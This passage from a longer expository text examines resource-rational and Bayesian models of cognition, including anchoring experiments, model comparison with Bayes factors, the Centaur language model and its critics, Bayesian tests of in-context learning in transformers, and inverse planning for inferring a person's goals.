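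An analysis has five steps. The researcher describes the problem and its ideal solution, then proposes which algorithms the mind might use, how much computation they use and how much accuracy is worth. She works out which of those algorithms is best and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, she revises the problem or the assumed limits and repeats the process until the predictions are good or the assumptions are realistic enough. Lieder and Griffiths call this last step "a double-edged sword", because a careless modeller could use it to fit behaviour that is simply irrational.

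### A price for every answer

Suppose a woman estimates how long a journey will take by imagining it k times and averaging the results. Her expected loss from error is 100/k, which is the right form if the imagined journeys are independent and the loss grows with the square of the error. Each imagined journey, or sample, costs her c. Then

total loss = 100/k + ck

This is lowest where its slope, −100/k² + c, is zero, so the best number of samples is k = 10/√c.

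| Cost per sample | Best number of samples | Loss from error | Cost of sampling | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A modeller can also use the formula backwards, to find the cost that would make the woman's number of samples optimal. That cost is 100/49, or about 2, if she takes 7 samples, and 0.25 if she takes 20. Every possible k has such a cost, so someone who chooses c after watching her has learned nothing about whether she is resource-rational.

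The theory can be tested only if c stays the same from one task to another. Suppose she takes 5 samples, which implies that c is 4, and then faces a journey on which errors do four times as much harm. The loss from error is now 400/k, and the best number of samples is 10. If she takes 5 again, the model is wrong. This test doesn't require knowing c, because quadrupling the loss from error should double the number of samples whatever c is.

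A modeller can still rescue the theory by saying that the penalty per sample is 16 in the new task, or that the woman has a hard limit of five samples and no penalty. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford point out in their commentary that published models use both penalties and hard limits, and that the two predict different reactions when the environment changes. The modeller can also change the loss. If it grows with the size of the error instead of its square, the expected loss is inversely proportional to the square root of k, and quadrupling the stakes should multiply the number of samples by about 2.5. Each of these is a reasonable hypothesis only if somebody tests it separately, because otherwise the only evidence for it is the result it was brought in to explain.

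Research by Andrew Howes and colleagues comes closer to that kind of check. They predicted how many items a person would memorize, based on three things an experimenter can set or measure: the penalty for misremembering, the person's memory capacity and the time it took to look up a forgotten item.

### Anchoring

People's estimates tend to stay too close to a number they have just considered, an effect called anchoring. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for an exact estimate. People gave higher estimates after a high number. This looks like a plain mistake, because they had seen that the number came from a wheel.

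Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that anchoring is a sensible way to save mental effort. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and considers small random changes to her estimate. She always accepts a more probable value and sometimes accepts a less probable one. After enough steps, her estimate no longer depends on where she started, but each step helps less than the one before.

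Suppose a person's anchor is 40 units away from the estimate she would reach with unlimited time, and each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance on average. The first six steps bring her 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3 and 2.6 units closer. If the time each step takes is as bad for her as 3 units of error, she should stop after five steps, still 13 units away. If it is only as bad as 1 unit, she should stop after ten steps, 4 units away. Either way, the best strategy leaves her estimate biased toward the anchor.

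The 2012 model was tested on data other researchers had already published. The group that built it later fitted a fuller version to more of the published experiments, and estimated the model's penalty for each step separately for different conditions. In one experiment, some people had to remember a string of eight letters while they made their estimates, and their estimates stayed closer to the anchor. The fitted penalty for a step, relative to the penalty for an error, was 4.58% for people remembering letters and 0.003% for everyone else. The best number of steps changes slowly with the penalty, so the two values had to differ by a factor of about 1,500 to fit the data. Nobody had measured the penalty for a step or for an error, so this is the same situation as in the example with k and c.

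Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, did better by setting the penalties for time and error themselves. They recruited people online to predict when a commuter's bus would leave, given the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten earlier departures. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points, or one cent. Every participant completed rounds under all four conditions, losing 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither.

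The first experiment provided no anchor, so Lieder and colleagues inferred one of about 7.5 minutes' delay from the pattern of errors. In the second experiment, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, which was three minutes after either the first or the second scheduled bus. The later time raised the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or left incomplete data, the researchers had 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor toward the true value, as a share of the total distance.

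| | No penalties | Penalty for error | Penalty for time | Both penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No anchor provided | 43.6% | 57.8% | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Anchor provided | 30.0% | 44.4% | 24.5% | 32.0% |

People moved further from the anchor when errors were heavily penalized and less far when taking time was. Both effects were statistically significant in both experiments. The size of the error penalty's effect in the second experiment is uncertain, because the paper's text gives a rise from 31.2% to 34.2%, while the figures in its table imply a rise from about 27% to 38%.

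The directions of these effects were predicted in advance, since they follow from the 2012 model, but their sizes were not. Lieder and colleagues do not mention registering their predictions before collecting the data. The directions also do little to distinguish the model from other theories, because almost any theory in which people respond to incentives implies that they will hurry when slowness costs them money. The prediction for provided anchors was riskier, because Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich had argued in 2006 that people adjust only from anchors they think of themselves. But another group had already reported in 2010 that incentives could increase adjustment from provided anchors too. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, with only two levels of each penalty, cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way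 of thinking.

The exact percentages do not fit the theory well. When people lost points for time but not for errors, someone who cared only about points would have clicked at once, yet in the first experiment people covered a fifth of the distance. When they lost points for errors but not for time, that person would have kept adjusting for as long as it helped, yet people covered only 58%. A plausible explanation is that people like to be right and dislike wasting time even when neither affects their points, but this adds an unmeasured penalty to every condition.

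People also may not adjust step by step at all. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence for the traditional account that people move away from the anchor in one direction and stop too soon. The resource-rational model allows steps in either direction, so this finding does not refute it, but the finding does make it less safe to assume that anchoring comes from an adjustment process that ends early.

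### Where the limits come from

Lieder and Griffiths set a sensible standard for the limits that a modeller assumes. Ideally, researchers should measure them independently, with physiological data or tests of mental capacity. If they have to estimate a limit by fitting the model, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other phenomena, and test the assumed limit later. Lieder and Griffiths concede that researchers often have to fit the limits, which can make the models hard to falsify in practice. In their reply to the commentaries, they also say that their approach adds two degrees of freedom to the usual prior, data and utilities: the resources a person has and the penalty for using them. They count this as an advantage, because resources differ between children and adults and can change with mental illness. The added freedom helps explain such differences, but it also makes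 the models looser than ordinary Bayesian ones until somebody measures the resources.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that nothing restricts what can count as a limit. Models of decisions limit time, models of memory limit storage, and models of reasoning limit the number of variables. They fear this freedom will lead to "just-so" theorising, and propose a single limit instead, the amount of information that a mind can store or transmit. An agent with limited memory then has to compress what it knows in the way that harms its performance least. A chess player cannot store the best move for every position, but can remember to control the centre of the board. Lieder and Griffiths reply that limits differ in kind, since a shortage of time is not a shortage of memory. They are probably right, but a single limit would be easier to apply across tasks.

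Cvetomir Dimov argues that progress is slow because even simple behaviour depends on most of the mind at once, which makes any one part hard to measure. He recommends taking the limits from a detailed cognitive architecture such as ACT-R, which already accounts for behaviour in hundreds of tasks. In reply, Lieder and Griffiths welcome this but add that assuming optimality can itself help identify the limits. This is how 5 samples implied a cost of 4. The same inference cannot also test optimality, because the researcher assumed optimality to get the 4.

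Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, whose earlier criticisms were about selective modelling, think the whole approach is a retreat from the claim that people are optimal. They list errors that are hard to explain as ways of saving effort. Hundreds of people have died taking selfies, and parachutists have forgotten to pull the ripcord. People can recognise hundreds of faces from school but forget a ten-digit passport number, even though memory tricks show that the brain can do better with training. Lieder and Griffiths answer, correctly, that a strategy can be best on average and still fail sometimes. They also suggest that human memory may be well suited to the environments in which it evolved and not to the twenty-first century. That may also be true, but it lets the modeller choose the environment as well as the limits.

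Limits on thinking have the most trouble explaining why people change their minds in the wrong direction. A shortage of time could explain why someone responds too little to evidence, but Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues describe cases in which people do the opposite of what the evidence supports. In one experiment, participants lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it together with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the single box felt heavier than all three. Lieder and Griffiths reply with a model in which people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate toward what is usual, and multiply them. With a suitable prior, the single box comes out heavier. This explanation depends on the prior and involves no limit on thinking, so it faces the older objection that a modeller can choose a prior to fit the data.

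### A method or a claim about people

Dobromir Rahnev's commentary distinguishes whether people adapt to their limits from whether they adapt optimally. A healthy adult will sprint if asked to run 60 metres and jog if asked to run 1,000, so people clearly adapt, but the jogger may not keep to the best possible pace. Resource-rational analysis can be a useful way to study her even if she doesn't, so its success would not show that her pace is optimal.

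Rahnev thinks the claim that people really are rational within their limits should be supported by models that researchers specify in advance and that have no free parameters. If a model explains someone's choices by a distorted sense of probability, for example, the researchers should already have established how that person distorts probabilities. He says very few papers do this. Testing a model doesn't require such a strict standard, since a model with one free parameter can easily fail to fit behaviour at ten different stakes. But the standard is reasonable for the stronger claim, because a free parameter can be adjusted to fit the very departures from rationality that the researcher is looking for.

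Rahnev finds both questions mixed together in the original article. Lieder and Griffiths call resource rationality a "methodological device", but they also write that people's ways of deciding "appear to be surprisingly resource-rational". Lieder (2020) is less cautious in a summary of his thesis and says he refutes the predominant view of anchoring and of the availability bias, the tendency to judge events by how easily they come to mind.

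In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths accept most of Rahnev's argument. They agree that their method could not prove that people are resource-rational, even if they are, and that its successes show only that the assumption is useful. They say they are not arguing that the human mind is rational. This is a good defence of the method, but an engineer would also want a reason to expect near-optimal behaviour in untested tasks. If optimality is only a way to find candidate models, a model's success in one task does not provide that reason.

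It may also be impossible to identify the best strategy. Rahnev notes that the full version of the theory averages over every environment that shaped a person, including those of her ancestors, and nobody can describe all of these. Choosing the best way to think is also harder than the original problem, so Lieder and Griffiths expect people to use heuristics even for choosing heuristics, and sometimes to be too hasty or too slow. So far, researchers have worked out best strategies only for laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure.

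Ma and Woodford question whether some of the models optimise anything. In several of them, a person draws a few samples and acts on the result, and it is unclear where she weighs performance against effort. Lieder and Griffiths reply that their formula covers these models. In the anchoring model, for instance, people choose the number of steps optimally. In another model the number of samples is fixed, and they treat this as a case where every strategy takes the same effort. The reply settles the mathematical point, but because the formula covers both optimised and fixed numbers, it can't be used to determine which applies to a person.

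Heuristics might also work well for reasons unrelated to saving effort. Gerd Gigerenzer and others have shown that a simple rule that uses only the most important information can be more accurate than a complicated one that uses all of it. If that is why people use the simple rule, they should keep using it even when thinking takes no effort, whereas people who use it only to save effort should drop it. Marcus has argued that many heuristics are clumsy accidents of evolution, in which case they need not be the best answer to any problem. Even if a resource-rational model fits behavior well, researchers cannot rule out either account until they test the accounts against each other.

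### When a designer sets the limit

A probabilistic program's code specifies the limit on thinking as well as the prior. On a morning when the household robot's owner fills the kettle, the robot should always ask her what she wants, because the probabilities of tea (43%) and coffee (57%) are both below its 60% threshold for fetching a drink without asking.

Suppose the designer has the robot save time by drawing five samples from the posterior instead of calculating it exactly, and the robot fetches a drink if at least four of the five agree. It will then fetch a drink on about 40% of the mornings when it should ask. With 500 samples the figure is still about 9%, and with 5,000 it is about 2 in 100,000. Anyone who reads the code can calculate these figures before switching the robot on.

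If the robot's time is valuable enough, taking five samples may well be the resource-rational choice, even though the robot will still break its rule on four such mornings in ten. The formula allows this because it weighs wrong drinks against seconds saved. A designer who wants the rule to hold has to first exclude every strategy that breaks it too often, then choose the fastest of the rest.

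## How model comparison can count against a Bayesian account

A researcher who cannot measure a person's priors or mental limits can still test a Bayesian model by comparing it with rivals. Both sides of the dispute over Bayesian psychology accept this in principle. A fair comparison is difficult because a model with more adjustable parameters usually fits the data better, even if it is no closer to the truth.

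### How averaging penalises flexibility

The usual Bayesian remedy is the marginal likelihood, the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameters according to their prior. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets 8 heads, in some particular order. A sharp model assumes that heads has a probability of exactly 0.8. A flexible model treats every probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Their marginal likelihoods are

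sharp model: 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067

flexible model: the average of p⁸(1 − p)² over all p = 1/495 ≈ 0.0020

The sharp model wins by about 3.3 to 1. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds of the two models gives their posterior odds. The flexible model loses even though 0.8 is one of its possible settings, because the average also includes settings like 0.1, under which 8 heads would be extremely unlikely. With 5 heads, the figures are about 0.00010 for the sharp model and 0.00036 for the flexible one, so the sharp model loses by about 3.4 to 1.

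Each model has a total probability of 100% to spread over the possible results, and the flexible model spreads it evenly:

| Number of heads | Sharp model | Flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 9.1% |

The sharp model can win by a wide margin near 8 heads only because it gives almost no probability to 4 or fewer.

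We get the same marginal likelihood if we have a model forecast one toss at a time and multiply the probabilities it gave to the actual results. After h heads in n tosses, the flexible model's forecast for heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). This forecast starts at 1/2 and takes several tosses to get close to 0.8. The poor early forecasts lower the model's marginal likelihood, which is the penalty for its flexibility.

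The result also depends on the flexible model's prior. Suppose that prior puts p somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9. After 8 heads, the sharp model then leads by only about 1.1 to 1, instead of 3.3 to 1. Or suppose the prior describes a trick coin that lands on one side at least 90% of the time, without specifying which side. After 5 heads, the flexible model loses to the sharp one by about 98 to 1, whereas with an even prior it wins. The tosses are the same in both cases, and both versions of the flexible model have infinitely many settings. A researcher who wants a rival model to lose can therefore lower its marginal likelihood by giving it a foolish prior.

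A Bayes factor also compares only models that someone has proposed. If the ten tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, the flexible model still beats the sharp one by 3.4 to 1, but a model of a coin that always alternates would beat the flexible model by almost 1,400 to 1.

### What other tests can catch

Held-out prediction means fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. If a company adjusted its umbrella program until it got all 500 recorded mornings right, this test could show that the program does badly on other mornings. Held-out prediction also penalizes a vague prior less than the marginal likelihood does. After 1,000 tosses with 800 heads, the flexible coin model forecasts heads with a probability of 0.799, and it will predict the next 100 tosses almost as well as the sharp model. The marginal likelihood would still count its poor early forecasts.

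The held-out mornings normally come from the same place and season as the others, so a program can pass the test while depending on something that is true only of that place and season. Testing it under new conditions can reveal this. For example, the "intuitive physics" model fitted people's judgments of many different towers but then failed on balance beams.

Researchers can also check the comparison method through model recovery, which means running it on data simulated from a known model. If the ten tosses come from a coin with an 80% chance of heads, the Bayes factor favours the sharp model 88% of the time. If they come from the flexible model, with a new random p for each set of ten, it favours the flexible model only 64% of the time, because any result with 7 or more heads favours the sharp model. A win for the sharp model after ten tosses is therefore fairly weak evidence, and researchers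 can work this out before they toss the coin.

Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that psychologists were too impressed by good fits. They wrote that a fit is persuasive only if the theory ruled out other results, the data were precise enough to show which result occurred, and the ruled-out results were plausible. The flexible coin model can be set to match any proportion of heads exactly, so a match is no evidence for it. The last condition is easier to overlook. A theory that people prefer winning $10 to losing $10 rules out half of the possible choices, but nobody expected people to prefer the loss.

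### Estimating priors instead of assuming them

Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers, who had replicated the study of everyday predictions, proposed in 2017 that Bayesian psychologists separate two projects. In the first, researchers use a Bayesian model as a standard of optimal behaviour and test whether people meet it. In the second, they drop the claim of optimality, use the model to describe how people think, and estimate people's priors from their behaviour. Tauber and colleagues recommended combining this descriptive approach with formal model comparison.

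A model with an estimated prior has more freedom to fit people's answers, but it can still fail. In the film question, the ideal prediction is 2^(1/γ) times the takings so far, where γ describes how quickly large totals become rare. Suppose students predict a total of $20 million for a film that has made $10 million. Then γ must be 1, and the model must predict $80 million for a film that has made $40 million. If the students say $50 million instead, no prior of this form can fit both answers.

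The estimate is accurate only if the rest of the model is right. The formula assumes that we are equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings. Suppose the students instead assume that every film that reaches $10 million is equally likely to come up at that point. The multiplier is then 2^(1/(γ − 1)), and predicting double the takings implies that γ is 2. Both versions predict the same answer for every film, so asking about more films would never reveal which prior the students have. This is a failure of identifiability, which requires different settings of a model to predict different data. A psychologist could avoid this problem by asking the students directly how much films usually make, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did for the reigns of pharaohs.

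Dropping the claim of optimality seems right even for models that outperform their rivals, as the philosopher Arnon Levy argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* Most current models assume that the mind only approximates Bayes' rule, often very roughly. In the falling-towers model, people run three to seven simulations before they answer. Such rough approximations can produce classic probability errors, so a model could predict people's judgments perfectly even if those people reason badly.

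### Contests over risky choices

Neural networks are strong competitors to Bayesian models because they can learn patterns that no theorist thought of. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review a series of contests on risky choice. Contestants had to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles, such as a sure $3 and a 50% chance of $8.

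The 2015 contest gave entrants data on 90 pairs of gambles and scored their entries on other pairs. Models by psychologists and economists generally beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known heuristics. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning beat the psychological theories. Joshua Peterson and colleagues then analysed choices between more than 10,000 pairs, and an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory.

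Peterson and colleagues also used networks to find the best-fitting version of each older theory. In expected utility theory, the decision rule in the household robot, the value of a gamble is the sum of p × u(x) over its outcomes, where p is the probability of an outcome and u(x) its utility. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory replaces p with a weight π(p), because people seem to treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Theorists normally pick simple formulas for u and π, but Peterson and colleagues had a network learn the curves that fitted best. If a theory still loses the comparison with those curves, its defenders can't blame the choice of formula, so this method tests the whole theory rather than one version of it.

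A mixture of the classic theories eventually predicted choices as well as the unconstrained network did, and it reached high accuracy with much less data. How the models rank therefore depends partly on the size of the dataset. A theory's built-in assumptions make up for the lack of data when there are only 90 pairs, but they can limit its accuracy when there are 10,000.

A network that predicts better than a model people can understand can also help improve that model. Mayank Agrawal and colleagues did this with data from the Moral Machine project, which collected over 10 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a crash. They trained a network to predict the decisions, looked for those it predicted better than a simple model did, and added the missing features to the simple model until it predicted about as well. An engineer can then examine each of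 those features and decide whether a car should use it.

Comparing models on behaviour alone cannot show that a mind contains an explicit prior. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, illustrate this with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long. If the average lengths of species are centred on 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2, the best forecast for the next insect is about 13.8 centimetres. A network trained on enough simulated species learns to make nearly the same forecasts, although nobody has written a prior into it. In principle, such a network can reproduce any behaviour that a Bayesian model captures.

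### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended the comparison to much of experimental psychology. They transcribed 160 experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants, and fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on them to produce Centaur. For the main test, they held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment from the training data and had Centaur predict each person's next choice from their earlier ones.

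The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of people's choices, so lower is better. The "specialised model" is one that cognitive scientists built for the type of task in question.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
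| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, the scores mean that Centaur gave a geometric average probability of about 64% to the choices people actually made, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur won in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well under new conditions, such as a familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Its win with three options is less impressive because the specialised model did barely better than 1.10, the score for random guessing.

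The test was also somewhat unfair to the specialised models, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Researchers usually fit such a model to each participant separately and use it to predict that participant's later choices. Here the specialised models had to predict the choices of participants they had not been fitted to, while Centaur could adapt to each new participant from the earlier choices in its prompt.

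A more serious criticism is that a model can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person. Imagine a game with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, where the payout rates swap halfway through 100 rounds. A player who notices the swap after five rounds chooses one machine 55 times and then the other 45 times. A model that always predicts the player will repeat the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it never switches machines when it plays the game itself.

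Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a game like this. It predicted the choices of simulated learners better than Llama did, but when it played on its own, it switched less clearly than Llama, and in some runs it didn't switch at all. They also tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which players work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test, and a specialised model beat it at predicting people's choices and at playing like them.

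Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play another slot-machine task by itself. They found that it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how often the players chose the better machine at each step. People explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they learn, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Researchers can therefore run similar simulations and disagree about whether a model is humanlike, because they compare different features of the behaviour.

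Centaur may not need to understand a task to predict people's choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), from Zhejiang University, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did not follow the order, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the choices. People's choices contain habits, such as repeating or alternating, and Centaur was trained on millions of examples. It predicted better with the real instructions, so it made some use of them. But the results also count against the specialised models, which had the right task and still predicted less well.

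*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur could model data from any domain, including data that no human produced, and therefore proposes no mechanism of thought. The distinction between a framework and a model applies here too. The framework, fine-tuning a language model, could fit almost anything, but the finished model, Centaur, does not. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's moves 64% of the time, but those of artificial players with matching statistics only 35% of the time.

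Centaur's results count against the specialised models, some of which are Bayesian, because they show regularities in people's choices that those models miss. The results don't show which assumption is wrong or provide a better one that a reader could inspect. A designer who wants an assistant with an explicit model of its user would get better predictions from Centaur in many experiments, but wouldn't get a list of the user's goals to check.

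### Testing whether language models are Bayesian

The same methods can test Bayesian accounts of neural networks, which are easier to study than people because researchers can control everything they learn from. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

The martingale test of Falck and colleagues in 2024 is especially useful because a defender can't escape it by choosing another prior. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the flexible coin model's forecast for heads is 75%. If the model then invents another toss, there is a 75% probability that the toss is heads and the forecast rises to 10/13. Otherwise, the forecast falls to 9/13. The average is still 75%, and under any other prior on the coin's bias, the average would also equal the forecast before the invented toss. If a language model's average forecast changes when it invents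 data, it is not doing Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed bias. A defender could suggest that the language model assumes the coin's bias changes with wear, but that is a new assumption that needs its own evidence.

Falck and colleagues found other failures besides the drift over long runs of invented data. After 50 real coin tosses, GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins when it invented only 25 more. With numbers from a bell curve, every model in the main test except GPT-3.5 failed even on a short run. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also fell too slowly as the models received more data. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that these were small artificial problems, and the models are now old.

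Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context, and read off the exact probability of each option. On average, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five answers it had given independently removed most of the drift.

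Kim and colleagues say that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. Even a language model with the full property can be coherent about its own answers without being right about the question. For example, a model that picks its first answer at random and then repeats it forever has the property, since its average forecast never changes. It behaves like a Bayesian who was certain from the start that all the answers would be the same.

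### Predicting which strategy a network learns

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines which of two Bayesian predictors a network resembles at each stage of its training. In the simplest task, a small transformer learned to predict the next ball in sequences drawn from a set of urns, each with its own mix of coloured balls. Each sequence came from a single urn.

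A memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the urns used in training, and it infers which of them the balls are coming from. A generalising predictor has a prior that covers every possible mix. Suppose there were only two training urns, with 20% and 80% red balls. After 80 reds in 100 draws, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.80 and the generalising one gives it 0.79, so their forecasts are hard to tell apart. But after 60 reds in 100 draws from a new urn, the generalising predictor's forecast is 0.60, while the memorising predictor's is still 0.80 because it assigns almost all its probability to the 80% urn.

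Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a comparison between these predictors. In their account, the network's output is a weighted average of the two predictions, and the weights come from

log odds of memorising over generalising = γN^(1−α)ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does, on average, on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The first term is the log of a Bayes factor, and it grows as training goes on. The second is a prior against complicated solutions. The memorising predictor is more complex because it has to store every urn, so the network generalises early in training. Later the evidence outweighs the prior, and the network switches to memorising. With more urns, the memorising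 predictor has more to store, so the switch comes later.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, to a subset of conditions from 11 training runs, then predicted the network's outputs in the other conditions. They repeated this in 72 variations across three kinds of task. The average R² was 0.97 for a regression task, and the average rank correlation was also 0.97 for the urns. With only three adjustable numbers, the formula could not match so many conditions this well unless its form was roughly right.

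The formula also made predictions that could easily have been wrong. It implies that the time until the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of urns. This happened in the networks, although the last two observed switches strayed from the predicted curve. Allan Raventós and colleagues had claimed that, with enough different tasks, further training only brings a network closer to generalising. The formula implies that even then the network moves slowly toward memorising, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that it does.

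Some researchers had called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian, because memorising is the best response to the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is approximately Bayesian for a learner that prefers simple solutions and learns slowly from evidence. Critics of resource rationality object to similar replies, in which a modeller adds a limit so that the behaviour counts as rational. But these limits produced numerical predictions about new conditions, and the formula worked less well when Wurgaft and colleagues removed these assumptions.

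However, they compared only two strategies, which they chose because earlier studies had found them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compared four, on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In each strategy, the network either memorises or generalises, and uses the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs. During training, the network moved through distinct strategies, with pauses between them. But when there were many training sequences to learn, the network looked similar to both single-symbol strategies, because both were then close to guessing evenly among the symbols.

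*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) shows that this problem can arise even when two predictors have very different beliefs. Suppose two unknown numbers are known to add up to about 1. Under the first predictor's beliefs, each number is probably near a half. Under the second's, one number is 1 and the other is 0, with either order equally likely. Both predictors give an average forecast of 0 for the difference between the numbers, although the second predictor's beliefs allow only a difference of 1 or −1. A researcher who compared only average forecasts would call the predictors identical.

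Aswadi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the network continue a sequence many times. With coin tosses, the share of heads in each long continuation is one sample from the network's posterior for the coin's bias, so many continuations together approximate that posterior. Continuations from an empty prompt approximate its prior. Both were close to the correct answers for a network trained on coins of every bias. They then repeated the earlier experiments on memorising and generalising and found the same patterns, which makes it less likely that the patterns were a product of comparing only forecasts. The method relies on the network treating the order of the tosses as irrelevant, so it would be risky to use on the language models that failed Falck and colleagues' test.

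When a Bayesian account wins a comparison like these, it has done better than the rivals tested, under the conditions sampled. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from the training urns and left new urns for later work. But safety depends on what happens with new urns, and Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) note in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that a network's behaviour outside its training data depends on which strategy has prevailed. A developer could try the urn with 60% red balls halfway through training and see the network correctly forecast 0.60. With more training, the network's forecast for that urn could move to 0.80 while its score on the training urns kept improving.

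## Inferring people's goals from what they do

The household robot's code doesn't specify what its owner wants, so the robot has to infer this from her behaviour. The usual method is inverse planning, which looks for goals that would make her actions a sensible plan.

Suppose the owner is standing in a corridor, with the kitchen three steps to her left and her phone three steps to her right. The robot's prior is 20% that she wants tea from the kitchen and 80% that she wants her phone. It also needs a planner, which predicts her actions for each goal. If she wants tea, starting with a step to the left means a walk of three steps in total, and starting with a step to the right means five. People sometimes go the longer way, so many planners use the rule

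P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × total cost of reaching the goal when starting with that action)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably she chooses the cheaper action. At β = 0 she moves at random, and at a very high β she almost never goes the longer way. Researchers call someone who follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. With β = 1, she steps left with a probability of 88% if she wants tea and 12% if she wants her phone. The robot applies Bayes' rule after every step:

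| What she does | Probability if she wants tea | Probability if she wants her phone | Robot's belief that she wants tea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | | | 20% |
| Steps left | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| Steps left again | 88% | 12% | 93% |
| Steps back to the right | 12% | 88% | 65% |

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. Most people would guess that she had set off the wrong way and wanted her phone after all, but the robot still gives tea a higher probability. This is because it treats each step as a separate choice that might be a mistake.

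In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used inverse planning to model how people understand each other's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related field, tries to recover a person's whole reward function, which scores how good each outcome is. Both fields rely heavily on the Boltzmann rule. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which draws such inferences from written descriptions, also uses the rule and acknowledges that the rule covers only non-systematic errors.

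### People who plan only a few steps ahead

The corridor is easy because the robot can work out the best route to each goal. In a larger world, it would have to solve a hard planning problem for every goal before the person had moved. The computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided this in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* by assuming that people don't solve the whole problem either. In their model, a person looks ahead until they reach a randomly chosen limit on effort, follows the most promising partial plan, and plans again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

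The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the person acts, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight. SIPS extends a hypothetical plan only when the person reaches the end of it, which saves most of the computation. It also replaces hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and it can bring back a goal it dropped too early.

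One of the test tasks is a maze in which a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three coloured gems. In one run, the player used its first key on a door near the blue gem and got stuck, because it needed two other keys to reach the gem. SIPS still inferred that the player wanted the blue gem. Some older methods could not have inferred this, because they assume that people can always reach their goals.

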